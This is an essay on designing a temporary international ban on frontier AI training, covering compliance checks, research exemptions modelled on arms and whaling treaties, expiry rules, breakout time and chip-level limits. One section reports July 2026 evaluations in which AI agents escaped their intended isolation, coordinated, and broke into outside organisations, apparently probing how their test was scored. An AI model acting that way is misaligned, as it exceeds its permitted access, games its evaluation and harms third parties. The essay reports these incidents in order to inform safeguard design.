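The example ban doesn't restrict research, but the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does. In a 2026 paper, Scher asks how anyone could check compliance with such a restriction. The paper cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The study found that developers produced about half of these innovations with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, or around 10^21 FLOP.

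At the speed assumed for the example ban, eight chips take less than four days to perform 10^21 operations. The draft treaty leaves clusters of that size unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find them all. Lowering the threshold to eight chips wouldn't help much, since a researcher could do the same experiments with four chips in about a week.

A research ban could have some effect. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a bigger cluster to find out which are worth keeping. The number of people able to advance the frontier is probably in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for governments to identify most of them. Most would presumably stop if their work became a crime. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to 1–10% of its previous level, but he calls this speculative. The people who carried on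 might be the most determined or have government backing.

He lists 28 mechanisms that could help, though three of them are meant to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading, not to check compliance. To detect secret projects, he relies most on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. For known AI companies, he favours software that scans their code for forbidden experiments, with people investigating only when it finds something suspicious. Inspectors would have to make sure that each company submits all its code and that nobody has tampered with the software.

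He also proposes that inspectors review the code for training runs on monitored clusters and look for methods that nobody had published or declared. This doesn't depend on catching the research. A researcher might discover a better algorithm in a basement, but using it on a large model would require chips that inspectors are watching. The approach could work well as long as large training runs need large clusters, but it becomes less useful as the computation needed for a dangerous model falls.

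Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and automated research would make it worse. Today, a secret project needs skilled people, who may talk, leave or attract attention when they stop publishing. If AI models could do the research unaided, a government would need only the weights of a capable model and enough unregistered chips to run it.

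## How do exemptions become loopholes?

A government or company doesn't need to hide a banned system if an exemption lets it keep the system openly. The risk is greatest when whoever benefits from an exemption also decides what it covers. The example ban lets safety researchers use retained copies of annex models, but it sets no quota and names nobody to approve the work. Earlier bans handled quotas and approval in very different ways.

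### Mines kept for training

The Mine Ban Treaty lets members keep some mines to develop and teach ways of detecting, clearing and destroying them. They may keep only "the minimum number absolutely necessary". The treaty gives no figure, so each government decides how many it needs.

In 2025, 62 members of the Mine Ban Treaty were keeping about 110,000 mines for training, according to ICBL-CMC. The 24 largest holders had 96,709 of them. Finland had the most, 15,509, and used 82 in 2024. At that rate its stock would last 189 years. But Finland was about to leave the treaty and intended to lay mines along its border with Russia, so it could soon use its training mines as weapons. They would cover little of the border, which is about 1,340 kilometres long, at fewer than twelve mines per kilometre.

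Some members have never reported using any of the mines they kept. Landmine Monitor's *Mines Retained* listed seven in 2021: Burundi, Cape Verde, Djibouti, Nigeria, Oman, Sri Lanka and Togo. The 2025 list has only Burundi, Cape Verde, Oman and Togo, and Oman probably shouldn't be on it, since the same survey records it using 30 mines in 2024. The ICBL has warned that keeping mines for years without using them could amount to stockpiling, which the treaty forbids.

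Other members can't easily tell, because they depend on reports that are often missing. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention reported that by June 2024, 20 of the 62 countries that retained mines had sent no information on them for at least two years. Togo's last report was in 2004. Even up-to-date reports can be puzzling. Sri Lanka reported 7,339 mines in 2023 and said it used 2,304 the next year. That should have left 5,035, but it declared 6,121. It may have acquired more mines without reporting them. When a government doesn't report for two years, the treaty's president is supposed to contact it and offer help.

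Still, members now keep far fewer mines under the exemption. They originally kept almost 1.2 million and had destroyed 88% of them by 2021. The total has fallen by another 23% since then, though Sri Lanka accounts for nearly half of that fall. A hundred members now keep no mines, including 45 that once had some. Japan uses simulated mines in some of its training. Many governments seem to have needed live mines less than they first claimed.

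### A tonne of nerve agent

Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention lists the most dangerous agents, such as sarin, VX and mustard gas. A member may have no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total at any time, and may acquire no more than one tonne in a year. It may use them only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection, which includes testing gas masks.

The convention also limits where members make them. Each member may have one small main plant, where no reaction vessel holds more than 100 litres and the larger vessels together hold no more than 500. These limits keep the plant from quickly producing enough for a war. A second site may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes, and approved laboratories may each make up to the same amount for research or medicine. Each member declares every year what these sites made and used, and OPCW inspectors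 visit them. Members can send the chemicals only to each other, and sender and recipient must both notify the OPCW 30 days beforehand.

A fixed limit makes an inspector's job much easier. A country with 1.2 tonnes is breaking the rules whatever it says the chemicals are for, whereas nobody can say whether 15,509 mines are more than Finland needs. But laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine don't have to declare it, even though 100 grams of VX contains thousands of lethal doses. The convention also doesn't cap the number of such laboratories.

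A cap on copies would be much less effective for AI, since a single copy of a model is enough to do harm. An AI ban would have to limit something that affects how much harm a copy can do, such as the number of chips that run it or people with access to it.

### Whales killed for science

The whaling convention of 1946 lets governments grant their own exemptions. A member may license its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research" and set the number. An international committee of scientists reviews each proposal, but it can only comment. The convention also allows the sale of the meat.

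Members agreed a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982. Japan objected at first, withdrew its objection in 1986, and began a research programme in the Antarctic the following season. The programme killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years. Its successor, JARPA II, began in 2005 and aimed to kill 50 fin whales, 50 humpbacks and about 850 minke whales a year, roughly double the previous minke target. Shops and restaurants sold the meat, ostensibly to pay for the research, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2014).

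Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice in May 2010. In March 2014 the judges ruled by 12 votes to 4 that the permits for Japan's whaling programme JARPA II were not for scientific research. They asked whether the programme's design and scale were reasonable for its stated aims, without trying to define science or judge officials' motives (International Court of Justice, *Whaling in the Antarctic*, 2014).

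JARPA II did badly on this test. The judges found no evidence that Japan had studied whether non-lethal methods, such as taking tissue samples from live whales, could replace some of the killing. Japan had killed about 3,600 minke whales but could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, neither of which related to the programme's objectives. The programme had no end date. Catches had fallen to 103 minke whales by the 2012–13 season, yet Japan kept the target of 850 while maintaining that a much smaller catch could still give meaningful results, which implied that the research had never needed 850.

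An AI regulator could use the same test without having to prove that anyone was lying. A laboratory that says it is studying deception should be able to explain why it needs a certain number of chips, and it should eventually have results.

A court would probably be too slow to apply the test, though. The whaling case took 46 months from Australia's application to the ruling. If someone brought a similar case on the first day of the example ban, only 14 months of the ban would be left when the judges decided. Permits under the ban should therefore need approval in advance.

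The ruling also left the exemption in place. Payne (2014), in *Australia v. Japan*, pointed out that Japan had to revoke its permits for JARPA II but could continue its hunt in the North Pacific and still license whaling that met the convention's requirements. A scientific journal's editorial, *Landmark ruling on whaling from the International Court of Justice* (2014), noted reports from Japan that the country might stop only briefly before starting a new programme. Japan started one in late 2015, with a target of 333 minke whales a year. That October, it had also excluded disputes over living marine resources from the cases it automatically lets the court decide.

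### Experiments released one at a time

In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for certain gain-of-function experiments, which give a virus or other organism new or stronger abilities. The pause covered work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread through the air between mammals. Researchers could keep testing natural viruses unless they expected the tests to make the viruses more dangerous.

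The US health department's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014) allowed exceptions only if the head of the funding agency determined in writing that the research was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security". The National Institutes of Health first identified 18 projects that the pause might affect and asked the researchers to assess their own work. The final number was 21. Ten of these later received exceptions, according to Infowarrior's *A Federal Ban on Making Lethal Viruses Is Lifted*, a repost of a New York Times article.

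The government released ten of the paused projects, almost half, which seems a lot for an exception limited to urgent cases. All ten may have deserved it, since MERS was a new disease and flu vaccines depend on knowing how the virus changes. But the people deciding worked for the agency that had chosen to fund the research, so they had a reason to think it was valuable. When NIH (2017) lifted the pause, the government replaced it with a review board at the health department, which examines such projects and considers whether a less risky experiment could answer the same question.

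The pause on gain-of-function research was narrower than a ban because it applied only to federal funding and was voluntary for researchers who already had grants. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* encouraged those researchers to stop. A similar pause for AI would have little effect on companies that pay for their own research.

### When police may scan a crowd

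The EU's AI Act has some of the most detailed exceptions in any AI law. Article 5 prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

1. Finding missing people or specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation.
2. Preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack.
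3. Locating or identifying a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious crime, such as murder or armed robbery, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

The police may look only for particular people, and each operation must be limited in time and area. Beforehand, they have to assess its effects on people's rights, register the system in an EU database, and get permission from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without permission but must request it within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they have to stop at once and delete the data and results. They have to report every use to two national regulators, and no one may make a decision that harms a person legally based on the system's output alone.

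This applies only if a member state passes a law allowing such use, so a country can have stricter rules than the EU or allow no exceptions at all.

Police can avoid some of the EU AI Act's conditions on live biometric identification by searching recorded footage later, under looser rules. To prevent evasion, the Act counts a system with a short delay as live, but it doesn't define how short. The exclusion for national security leaves a larger gap, since a government may be able to describe a counterterrorism operation as security work instead of policing.

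Someone who wanted to turn the exception into routine surveillance would need a judge's cooperation each time and would leave records. That is a much better safeguard than a definition of "necessary". However, the rule that lets police start before a judge approves would be unsafe for a dangerous AI model, because a judge can order the police to delete a list of faces but can't retrieve leaked weights.

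### Safety research that needs the banned model

An exemption for safety research is hard to avoid because some of that research needs the models that the ban takes out of service. To check whether unlearning has removed a model's hacking ability, regulators have to run the model and try to restore that ability. People developing methods to detect an annex model on someone's chips need a copy of the model to test their methods. Some kinds of deception may appear only in the most capable models, so experiments on weaker ones could give false reassurance.

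But a lot of safety research can use smaller models. For example, O'Brien and colleagues studied data filtering with models of 6.9 billion parameters. Applicants for retained copies should have to explain why a smaller model wouldn't be enough, much as the judges expected Japan to consider alternatives to killing whales.

The label "safety research" can also cover a very wide range of work, including work that makes models more capable. Safety researchers helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training. It then became a standard way of making chatbots more useful and easier to sell. Testing can also improve a model's abilities. To find out how well a model can hack, testers give it better software and more attempts, and the resulting system may be better at hacking than the one they started with.

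### Tests that reached real organisations

Even safety work done in good faith can cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations during evaluations.

The OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. METR, which investigated, reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

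On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including Mythos 5, had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Malicious code from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Some of the tests dated back to April, so the public learned of them at least three months later.

Both companies were doing what an exemption for safety research would normally permit. A regulator needs to know how well a model can hack, and the usual way to find out is to let it try. The tests harmed outsiders even though they fit the purpose of such an exemption, so a rule based only on the research's purpose would not have prevented the harm. An effective barrier between the tests and the internet would have been more useful. A limit on the number of agents running at once might also have made the attack on Hugging Face smaller.

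These cases show that listing a site on an official register does not guarantee that a model will stay there. They don't show that such tests do more harm than good, because without the tests, the companies might have discovered what their models could do only after releasing them to the public.

### An exemption with limits

The precedents suggest that an exemption should specify a number, a place, a purpose, an outside approver, a report and an end date.

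| | Mines | Schedule 1 chemicals | Scientific whaling | Gain-of-function pause | Live facial recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | "Minimum" necessary | One tonne per state | Each state decides | No quota | Only targeted people |
| Place | No limit | Approved sites, and laboratories making very small amounts | Each state decides | No specific limit | Set for each operation |
| Purpose | Training and developing techniques | Research, medicine, pharmaceuticals, protection | Scientific research | Urgent health or security need | Three listed purposes |
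| Outside approver | None | None, but outside inspectors | None | None, as the funding agency decides | Judge or independent authority |
| Report | Yearly | Yearly, plus notice of transfers | Each permit | Written decision | Every use |
| End date | None | None | None required | End of the pause | Set for each operation |

The exemption in the example ban could then read:

1. Three sites may hold retained copies. Each may run them on no more than 64 chips.
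2. The weights stay on computers at those sites that have no connection to any outside network.
3. Researchers may test for dangerous capabilities, try to remove them, or develop ways to verify the ban. They may not use the models for anything else, including building new models, and must show that a smaller or unlisted model would not be enough.
4. A panel that neither employs nor funds the researchers decides on each project within 30 days.
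5. Sites report on their work every month. They report any escape, theft or harm to outsiders within 24 hours.
6. Permission lasts twelve months and is renewable. A site destroys a copy once no approved project needs it.

The number of sites matters because someone could steal the weights from any of them. Suppose each site has a 2% chance of a leak each year, independently of the others. Over the four years between the destruction deadline and the expiry date, the chance of at least one leak would be about 22% with three sites and 80% with twenty. The 2% is an assumption, but at any plausible rate, the risk grows quickly with the number of sites.

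Sixty-four chips should be enough for experiments but not for a public service. They would produce about 110 million tokens a day at the speed assumed earlier for a trillion-parameter model. All 192 chips at the three sites would need 41 years to reach the training limit of 10^26 FLOP, so nobody could use the exemption to hide a forbidden training run. But 64 chips could fine-tune an annex model in less than a day and run it for a small group of hackers, so the network would still need to be cut off even with the cap.

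The panel may be the hardest part to get right. Few people understand frontier models well enough to judge these projects, and many of them work, or used to work, for the companies that would apply. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives a similar power to the coalition's own authorities, which must approve medium-sized training runs. An international panel would make it harder for a government to license itself, as Japan did. Governments could apply the same six limits to the training-capable chips they set aside for science.

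### What narrow exemptions cost

Safety researchers have good reason to object to having to wait for permission. One purpose of a temporary ban is to give them time to make AI safer. If they spend that time waiting, the ban may expire before they produce any results.

The government planned 12 months of deliberation for the gain-of-function pause, but the pause lasted 38. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* reports that NIH director Francis Collins thought the eleven projects without exceptions were probably obsolete by then. AI research moves faster than virology, so a three-year wait would probably damage it even more.

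Drafters can avoid much of the delay by approving projects rather than individual experiments. Suppose a project consists of eight two-month experiments, each of which depends on the one before. If every experiment needs a month for approval, the project takes 24 months. With a single month-long approval at the start, it takes 17. Researchers could then change their plans without new approval if they stayed within the approved purpose and the site's limits. Cutting the computers off from the internet would still make some tests less realistic and more expensive, but that seems acceptable after the incidents of July 2026.

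Narrow exemptions may also keep governments out of a ban or make them leave. ICBL-CMC reports that Cuba, Egypt, India, Iran, Pakistan and South Korea say they support the aims of the Mine Ban Treaty but can't join because of their security needs. Singapore has argued that a blanket ban may be counterproductive. Allowing more mines for training would do little to persuade these countries, since they want the option of using mines in war.

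Whaling is better evidence for the objection. The research exemption helped keep Japan in the whaling convention for about three decades after Japan withdrew its objection to the moratorium. Japan left in 2019, five years after losing in court, and resumed commercial whaling. It stopped hunting in the Antarctic and now whales only in its own waters, so Antarctic whales are arguably safer than they were under the exemption. But other countries now have less say over Japan's whaling.

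The equivalent demand in AI would probably be for a military exemption, since a government that wants annex models for its armed forces won't be satisfied with three research sites. Granting one might bring more countries into the ban, but it would leave the models with the organisations best able to use them as weapons and least willing to admit inspectors. More chips or faster approvals would be safer to offer, as long as outsiders could still check who was using the models and for what.

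## What happens when the time limit runs out?

Under the example ban, the training limit and the rules for retained copies lapse on the same day, five years after the ban starts. The research sites could then run their copies of the annex models on as many chips as they liked. The largest developers could exceed the old training limit within a month. The drafters have to choose the end date without knowing whether anyone will have made AI safer by then.

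### If nobody agrees

A ban can end on a fixed date, continue only if someone votes to renew it, or last until a condition is met. The main practical difference is that when the people in charge can't agree, a ban with a fixed date or a renewal vote lapses, while one tied to a condition stays in place.

Two pauses on facial recognition had fixed end dates. California banned police from using the technology on body cameras or their footage for three years from 1 January 2020, except to redact recordings before release. The legislature didn't renew the ban, so it lapsed on 1 January 2023. Italy's moratorium on facial recognition cameras in public places began in December 2021, with exemptions for courts and prosecutors, and for police who had the data protection authority's approval. It was due to end when parliament passed a law on the subject, or on 31 December 2023 at the latest, but parliament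 extended it to the end of 2025. Neither legislature had written permanent rules by the original date, so five years may not be enough to write the much harder rules that would have to replace an AI ban.

The American pause on gain-of-function research ran more than two years over its planned length and ended when the government had a new review process ready, so it was closer to a conditional ban than a time-limited one. A condition prevents a ban from lapsing through neglect, but it also lets whoever certifies the condition prolong the ban by doing nothing.

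For the example ban, a vote at the end of the fourth year would be safer than one just before expiry. If the vote failed, inspectors and governments would still have a year to prepare.

### The Iran deal's expiry dates

The best-documented case of a time-limited cap with inspections is the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers. Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium, and in return the other parties lifted sanctions. Fast-spinning centrifuges enrich uranium by raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations need a low share and bombs a very high one, but the same centrifuges can produce both.

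The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), the text of the Iran nuclear deal, set its limits to expire at different times. The Iran Primer's *Timing of Key Sunsets in Nuclear Deal* lists when each was due to end.

| Commitment | Length | Planned end |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium, all of the oldest type | 10 years | January 2026 |
| Enrichment to 3.67% at most, a stockpile under 300 kg, and no enrichment at the Fordow site | 15 years | January 2031 |
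| Monitoring of centrifuge production | 20 years | January 2036 |
| Monitoring of uranium mines and mills | 25 years | January 2041 |
| Never seeking nuclear weapons | Permanent | None |

Negotiators chose the limits to control Iran's breakout time, which for uranium means the time needed to produce enough material for one weapon. Building the weapon would take longer. According to Thalheimer, experts estimated in 2013 that Iran's breakout time was one to two months. Under the deal, it was more than a year.

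The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in July 2019. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported that by November 2024 Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in a week or less. In February 2025 Iran had 275 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, far above the deal's cap of 3.67%. Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that June.

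In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered the "snapback", a procedure for restoring United Nations sanctions if Iran broke the 2015 nuclear deal. The sanctions returned before the deal formally ended on 18 October, ten years after its adoption. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association called that date "relatively meaningless due to snapback", SpaceWar reported. Iran announced that it was no longer bound by the deal. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, had insisted that any attempt to reimpose sanctions after 17 October would be void, according to CGTN (2025).

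None of the main enrichment caps in the Iran nuclear deal lasted until its expiry date. The United States left the deal more than seven years before the first cap was due to end. But the expiry dates had weakened support for the deal from the start, because critics objected to the sunset clauses as well as to Iran having any right to enrich uranium (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A time limit may make a ban easier to negotiate but harder to defend at home afterwards.

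The snapback also had an expiry date, so the three European governments had to use it by October 2025 or lose it, whatever the state of their talks with Iran. An AI ban whose penalties expire with its limits would put its enforcers under the same pressure to act in its last months. A violator could also try to delay an investigation until the rules expired.

Iran also had reasons to distrust the timetable. In October 2023, the European Union was due to lift its remaining nuclear sanctions and the United States was due to remove some Iranians from its sanctions list. Neither did, because Iran was by then far outside the nuclear deal's limits. A company or government that accepts an AI ban because it is temporary has to believe that the other parties will let it end.

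Under the deal, monitoring of centrifuge production was due to continue for ten years after the cap on the number of centrifuges expired, so other countries would have had some warning if Iran had then expanded its programme. This seems well worth copying, and the example ban could keep the chip register and inspections for several years after the training limit lapses. The limit could also rise in steps instead of disappearing all at once.

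### Setting a pause by breakout time

A proposal from September 2026 would set the limits of an AI pause by breakout time, which is how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted model to a dangerous one. Regulators would estimate this time and adjust the limits until their estimate was at least two to three years. A model would count as dangerous if it could improve itself without human help or help people carry out a biological attack.

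The argument is that AI models help to build their successors, so the last stage of developing a dangerous model may be the quickest. A violator could start with a harmless model and need only a few more months of work to produce a dangerous one. The target breakout time of two to three years therefore includes a large margin for error. If regulators overestimate the breakout time by a factor of two or three, governments should still have about a year to respond.

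Regulators could lengthen the breakout time by allowing fewer chips or by lowering the permitted level of capability. Permitting a stronger model but only half as many chips might leave the breakout time unchanged. Regulators could also order companies to destroy the weights of their best models, which would force everyone to start from weaker models, though no weaker than the best open-weight ones.

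This is a better basis for a limit than whether today's models are dangerous, because it accounts for how long inspectors and governments need to act. But it requires an estimate that nobody can make with much confidence. Engineers can calculate a uranium breakout time from the number of centrifuges and the size of the stockpile, but nobody knows how much computation an AI model needs to improve itself unaided, or whether some undiscovered idea would greatly reduce that amount. Governments would probably argue most about the estimate when it required the most expensive cuts.

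The breakout time also depends on what a country keeps when it leaves. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft treaty may leave a short breakout time because it allows AI chips to exist. They allowed the chips so that people could keep using existing AI. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild.

Scher and colleagues propose a strict withdrawal clause. A country would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, remove its larger chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment from its territory or make them permanently unusable. Notice alone would achieve little, since 100,000 chips can perform 10^27 operations in 290 days, which is less than the notice period. The clause would be hard to enforce against a government that had already decided to leave. They note that North Korea left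 the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and that sanctions did not stop its weapons programme.

### How a fixed limit weakens

The example ban's limit of 10^26 FLOP stays the same for five years, but the computation needed for a given capability falls as developers find better training methods. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that it falls to a third each year. After five years, a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP would take

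10^26 ÷ 3^5 ≈ 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

At the speed assumed for the example ban, 1,000 chips could do this in twelve days. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, it would take about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which 100 chips could do in four days.

The threefold estimate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. That range implies a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold improvement each year, so the sixfold estimate is slightly above it. Modest differences in the annual rate compound into very large ones over five years.

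| Yearly improvement | FLOP needed after five years | Time on 1,000 chips | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5 × 10^24 | 153 days | 26 years |
| 3 times | 4 × 10^23 | 12 days | 2 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 × 10^22 | 9 hours | 23 days |

The last column matters because the draft treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. At the slowest rate, inspectors could safely ignore such a cluster for all five years. At the fastest, its owner could take less than the month between inspections to reproduce a capability that once needed one of the world's largest data centres.

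With threefold gains, a capability that took 10^27 FLOP at the start would fit within the example ban's limit after a little over two years. Developers could then reach it without breaking the ban or waiting for it to expire.

Progress may also be uneven. According to Scher and colleagues, Ho's team estimated that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Regulators would have time to lower the limit if progress were gradual, but a jump this large might leave them almost none.

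Supporters of a pause can reply that it would slow these gains, because researchers could no longer test their ideas in the largest training runs and less money and talent would go into the field. If progress ran at half its previous speed, the threefold rate would drop to about 1.7, close to the first row of the table. This reply is stronger for the draft treaty, which restricts research, than for the example ban, which doesn't. Under the example ban, companies could run unlimited experiments below 10^26 FLOP and would have a strong incentive to get more out of each permitted run. AI models that help with research could speed up the gains further.

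The drafters could instead lower the limit every year. To offset threefold annual gains, the example ban's limit would have to fall to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and about 4 × 10^23 after five. By then, 33 chips could reach the limit within a year, so inspectors would have to monitor far more chip owners than at the start.

Scher and colleagues would let the head of the treaty's technical body lower the threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would last thirty days unless the treaty's executive council, initially the United States and China, approved it. This allows a quick response to a new discovery, but either country could restore the higher threshold by refusing to approve the change.

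### Who decided that the company pauses were over

AI companies paused some of their own work several times in 2026. OpenAI paused training in August and September, and Anthropic had a several-week pause before the longer delay it announced in November. The companies themselves decided what these pauses covered and when they would end.

The scope varied a good deal. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Stopping a release protects the public from misuse of the model but does little to reduce the risks of the company using it internally.

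Anthropic's later delay postpones an earlier stage, pre-training, by at least six weeks, so the new model doesn't exist during that time. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. By Mathur's account, it has also repaired over 18,000 security flaws that it discovered in its own systems.

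The training delay left much of Anthropic's other work unaffected. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models, though it had continued to update its Mythos and Fable models in recent months. The Associated Press report carried by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, describes only the training delay.

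A company can keep improving its methods while pre-training is paused. If those methods become three times as efficient each year, six weeks of research would cut the computation needed for a given capability by about 12%. Anthropic could therefore start in January with a slightly better method than it had in November. The delay may be worthwhile for better security, but a six-week delay in training sets back the model's capabilities by less than six weeks.

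Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its safety progress by January. This is more cautious than a fixed six-week delay, but Anthropic wants to train the model and would also judge whether its own progress was sufficient. An outside body with access to the same evidence could make that judgement more credible, as the review panel would for research exemptions.

### Conditions for starting again

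The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* treats a full pause as a stopgap until the government has rules for resuming. During the pause, companies could use all their computing power to serve existing models to customers. They couldn't train new frontier models, but their engineers could still make existing ones cheaper to run, and they might stockpile training data for later.

The group, which forecasts AI progress, suggests several ways to restart. Companies might have to devote at least 70% of their computing power to outside customers and 25% to safety research that they publish. Regulators would measure the models' capabilities and change these shares if progress was too fast. Another option is to bar companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finishes training, a much longer wait than Amodei proposes.

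The group's preferred system, if the government could run it well, would let companies continue only while independent assessors judged the risk to be low enough. Its example limit is a 1% existential risk per month. A single company that stayed at that limit for five years would have about a 45% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, if the monthly risks were independent. The group admits aviation regulators accept only a tiny fraction of this risk, but it thinks an unrestricted race would be worse.

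The other difficulty is measuring the risk. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the same organisation, argued in November that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become, Common Dreams reported. They warned that approving models case by case could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". If they are right, a ban that ends when safety is proven may last indefinitely or be lifted on weak evidence.

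### Does the draft treaty have an exit plan?

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has unlimited duration, with a review conference every three years. They suggest several possible conditions for lifting its restrictions:

1. Researchers have solved alignment problems successfully for years. (Alignment means making AI systems act as people intend.)
2. Experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence.
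3. Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous models.
4. A cautious AI project exists under worldwide monitoring.

The conditions for lifting the restrictions aren't in the treaty's rules for ending or amending it, and the drafters say the details are open to debate. Any amendment needs the agreement of every member of the executive council, so if the United States thought the conditions had been met and China didn't, the restrictions would stay.

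Some critics say this is not an exit plan. They favour "Plan A", the AI Futures Project's proposal for slower, internationally controlled development. In their view, safety researchers need increasingly capable models, both to study and to use as assistants, so a halt that also restricts AI research could postpone the safety results needed to end it. They also doubt that a halt would last for decades, because governments change and a country could pull out at a dangerous moment. In war games that some of them have run, such agreements often broke down.

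Defenders answer that the treaty creates a body that can relax the rules once someone has a convincing case for safety. They think specifying that case now would be false precision, because people will know much more in ten or twenty years. The treaty's text gives them some support, since it lets the technical body authorise exceptions for safety evaluations and other work it considers safe, including training runs above the normal limit.

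The critics reply that a body which approved larger models step by step would be carrying out something very like Plan A. Both sides expect people to build more powerful AI eventually, and both want evidence of safety first. They disagree about whether it is safe to build stronger models to get that evidence. Scher and colleagues think it would be irresponsible to count on early human-level systems to solve alignment, because those systems may be misaligned or impossible to control. Supporters of Plan A think people can probably keep such systems under control long enough to get useful work from them.

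The treaty has a procedure for ending the halt, but no agreed test and no programme for producing the evidence. The missing programme seems the more serious gap. A test written today might well be wrong, whereas governments could start funding safety research on the first day and report the results at each three-year review. Scher and colleagues say a pause of around five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They prefer a treaty that leaders can end early to one leaders would have to renegotiate if the work took longer.

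## Can built-in technical limits replace monitoring?

Built-in technical limits could save inspectors a lot of work, but they can't replace monitoring. Inspections, permit panels and review conferences all depend on people who keep doing their jobs for as long as a ban lasts. A self-limiting mechanism would need fewer of these people because it works without an inspector. Armies have used mines with such mechanisms for decades, and in October 2026 a group of researchers proposed building a ten-year pause into AI chips. Somebody still has to watch the factories, the older chips and whoever can lift the limits. A chip that can't train a model may also be very good at running a dangerous one.

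### Mines that destroy themselves

Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, agreed in 1996, restricts mines without banning them. It requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each of these mines must also have a backup, such as a battery that runs flat, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

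If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines, up to 1,000 may be left after 30 days, but no more than ten may still work after 120 days. If 1,000 are left, the backup has to disable 99% of them. It can be this reliable because a battery goes flat without any signal or moving part. However, the 990 disabled mines still contain explosive, and nobody can tell by looking which ten still work, so clearance teams have to treat all 1,000 as live.

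The protocol's percentages are design requirements, and weapons can fall far short of them in a war. The Israeli M85 is one of dozens of small bombs that an artillery shell releases over a target. It has a self-destruct mechanism, and its maker claimed that fewer than 1% would fail to explode. Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern examined strike sites in southern Lebanon after the 2006 war for Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines. They estimated that about 10% had failed to explode, even though nobody had tried to defeat the mechanism.

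When governments negotiated the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997, the United States wanted to keep some self-destructing mines, but the other negotiators refused. Until it destroys itself, such a mine is no better than any other at distinguishing a soldier from a child, and mines dropped from aircraft land in areas that nobody has fenced off. An exemption would also have favoured countries that could afford self-destructing mines. And it would have complicated the rule, because finding an anti-personnel mine in a member's arsenal would no longer have been enough to suggest a violation.

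The refusal helped keep the United States out of the treaty. The United States, Russia and China are all parties to Amended Protocol II, so three governments that wouldn't accept a ban agreed to a technical limit.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in 2008, makes a very narrow exception. It exempts a weapon only if it carries fewer than ten submunitions, each of which weighs more than four kilograms and can detect and attack a single target. Each must also have an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic means of deactivating itself. The M85 weighs about 300 grams, far below the minimum. An official can count and weigh submunitions in advance, but can't confirm a failure rate until the weapons have been used. Drafters of AI bans could usefully do the same and favor limits that can be measured beforehand.

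### Why chips would fail together

Suppose a company owns 100,000 AI chips with a built-in limit on training, and the limit fails on 10% of them, the same failure rate as the M85's fuze. Those 10,000 chips could reach the example ban's limit of 10^26 FLOP in 290 days. If the built-in limit failed on only 1%, those 1,000 chips would need almost eight years, which is longer than the ban lasts, so a 1% failure rate seems low enough.

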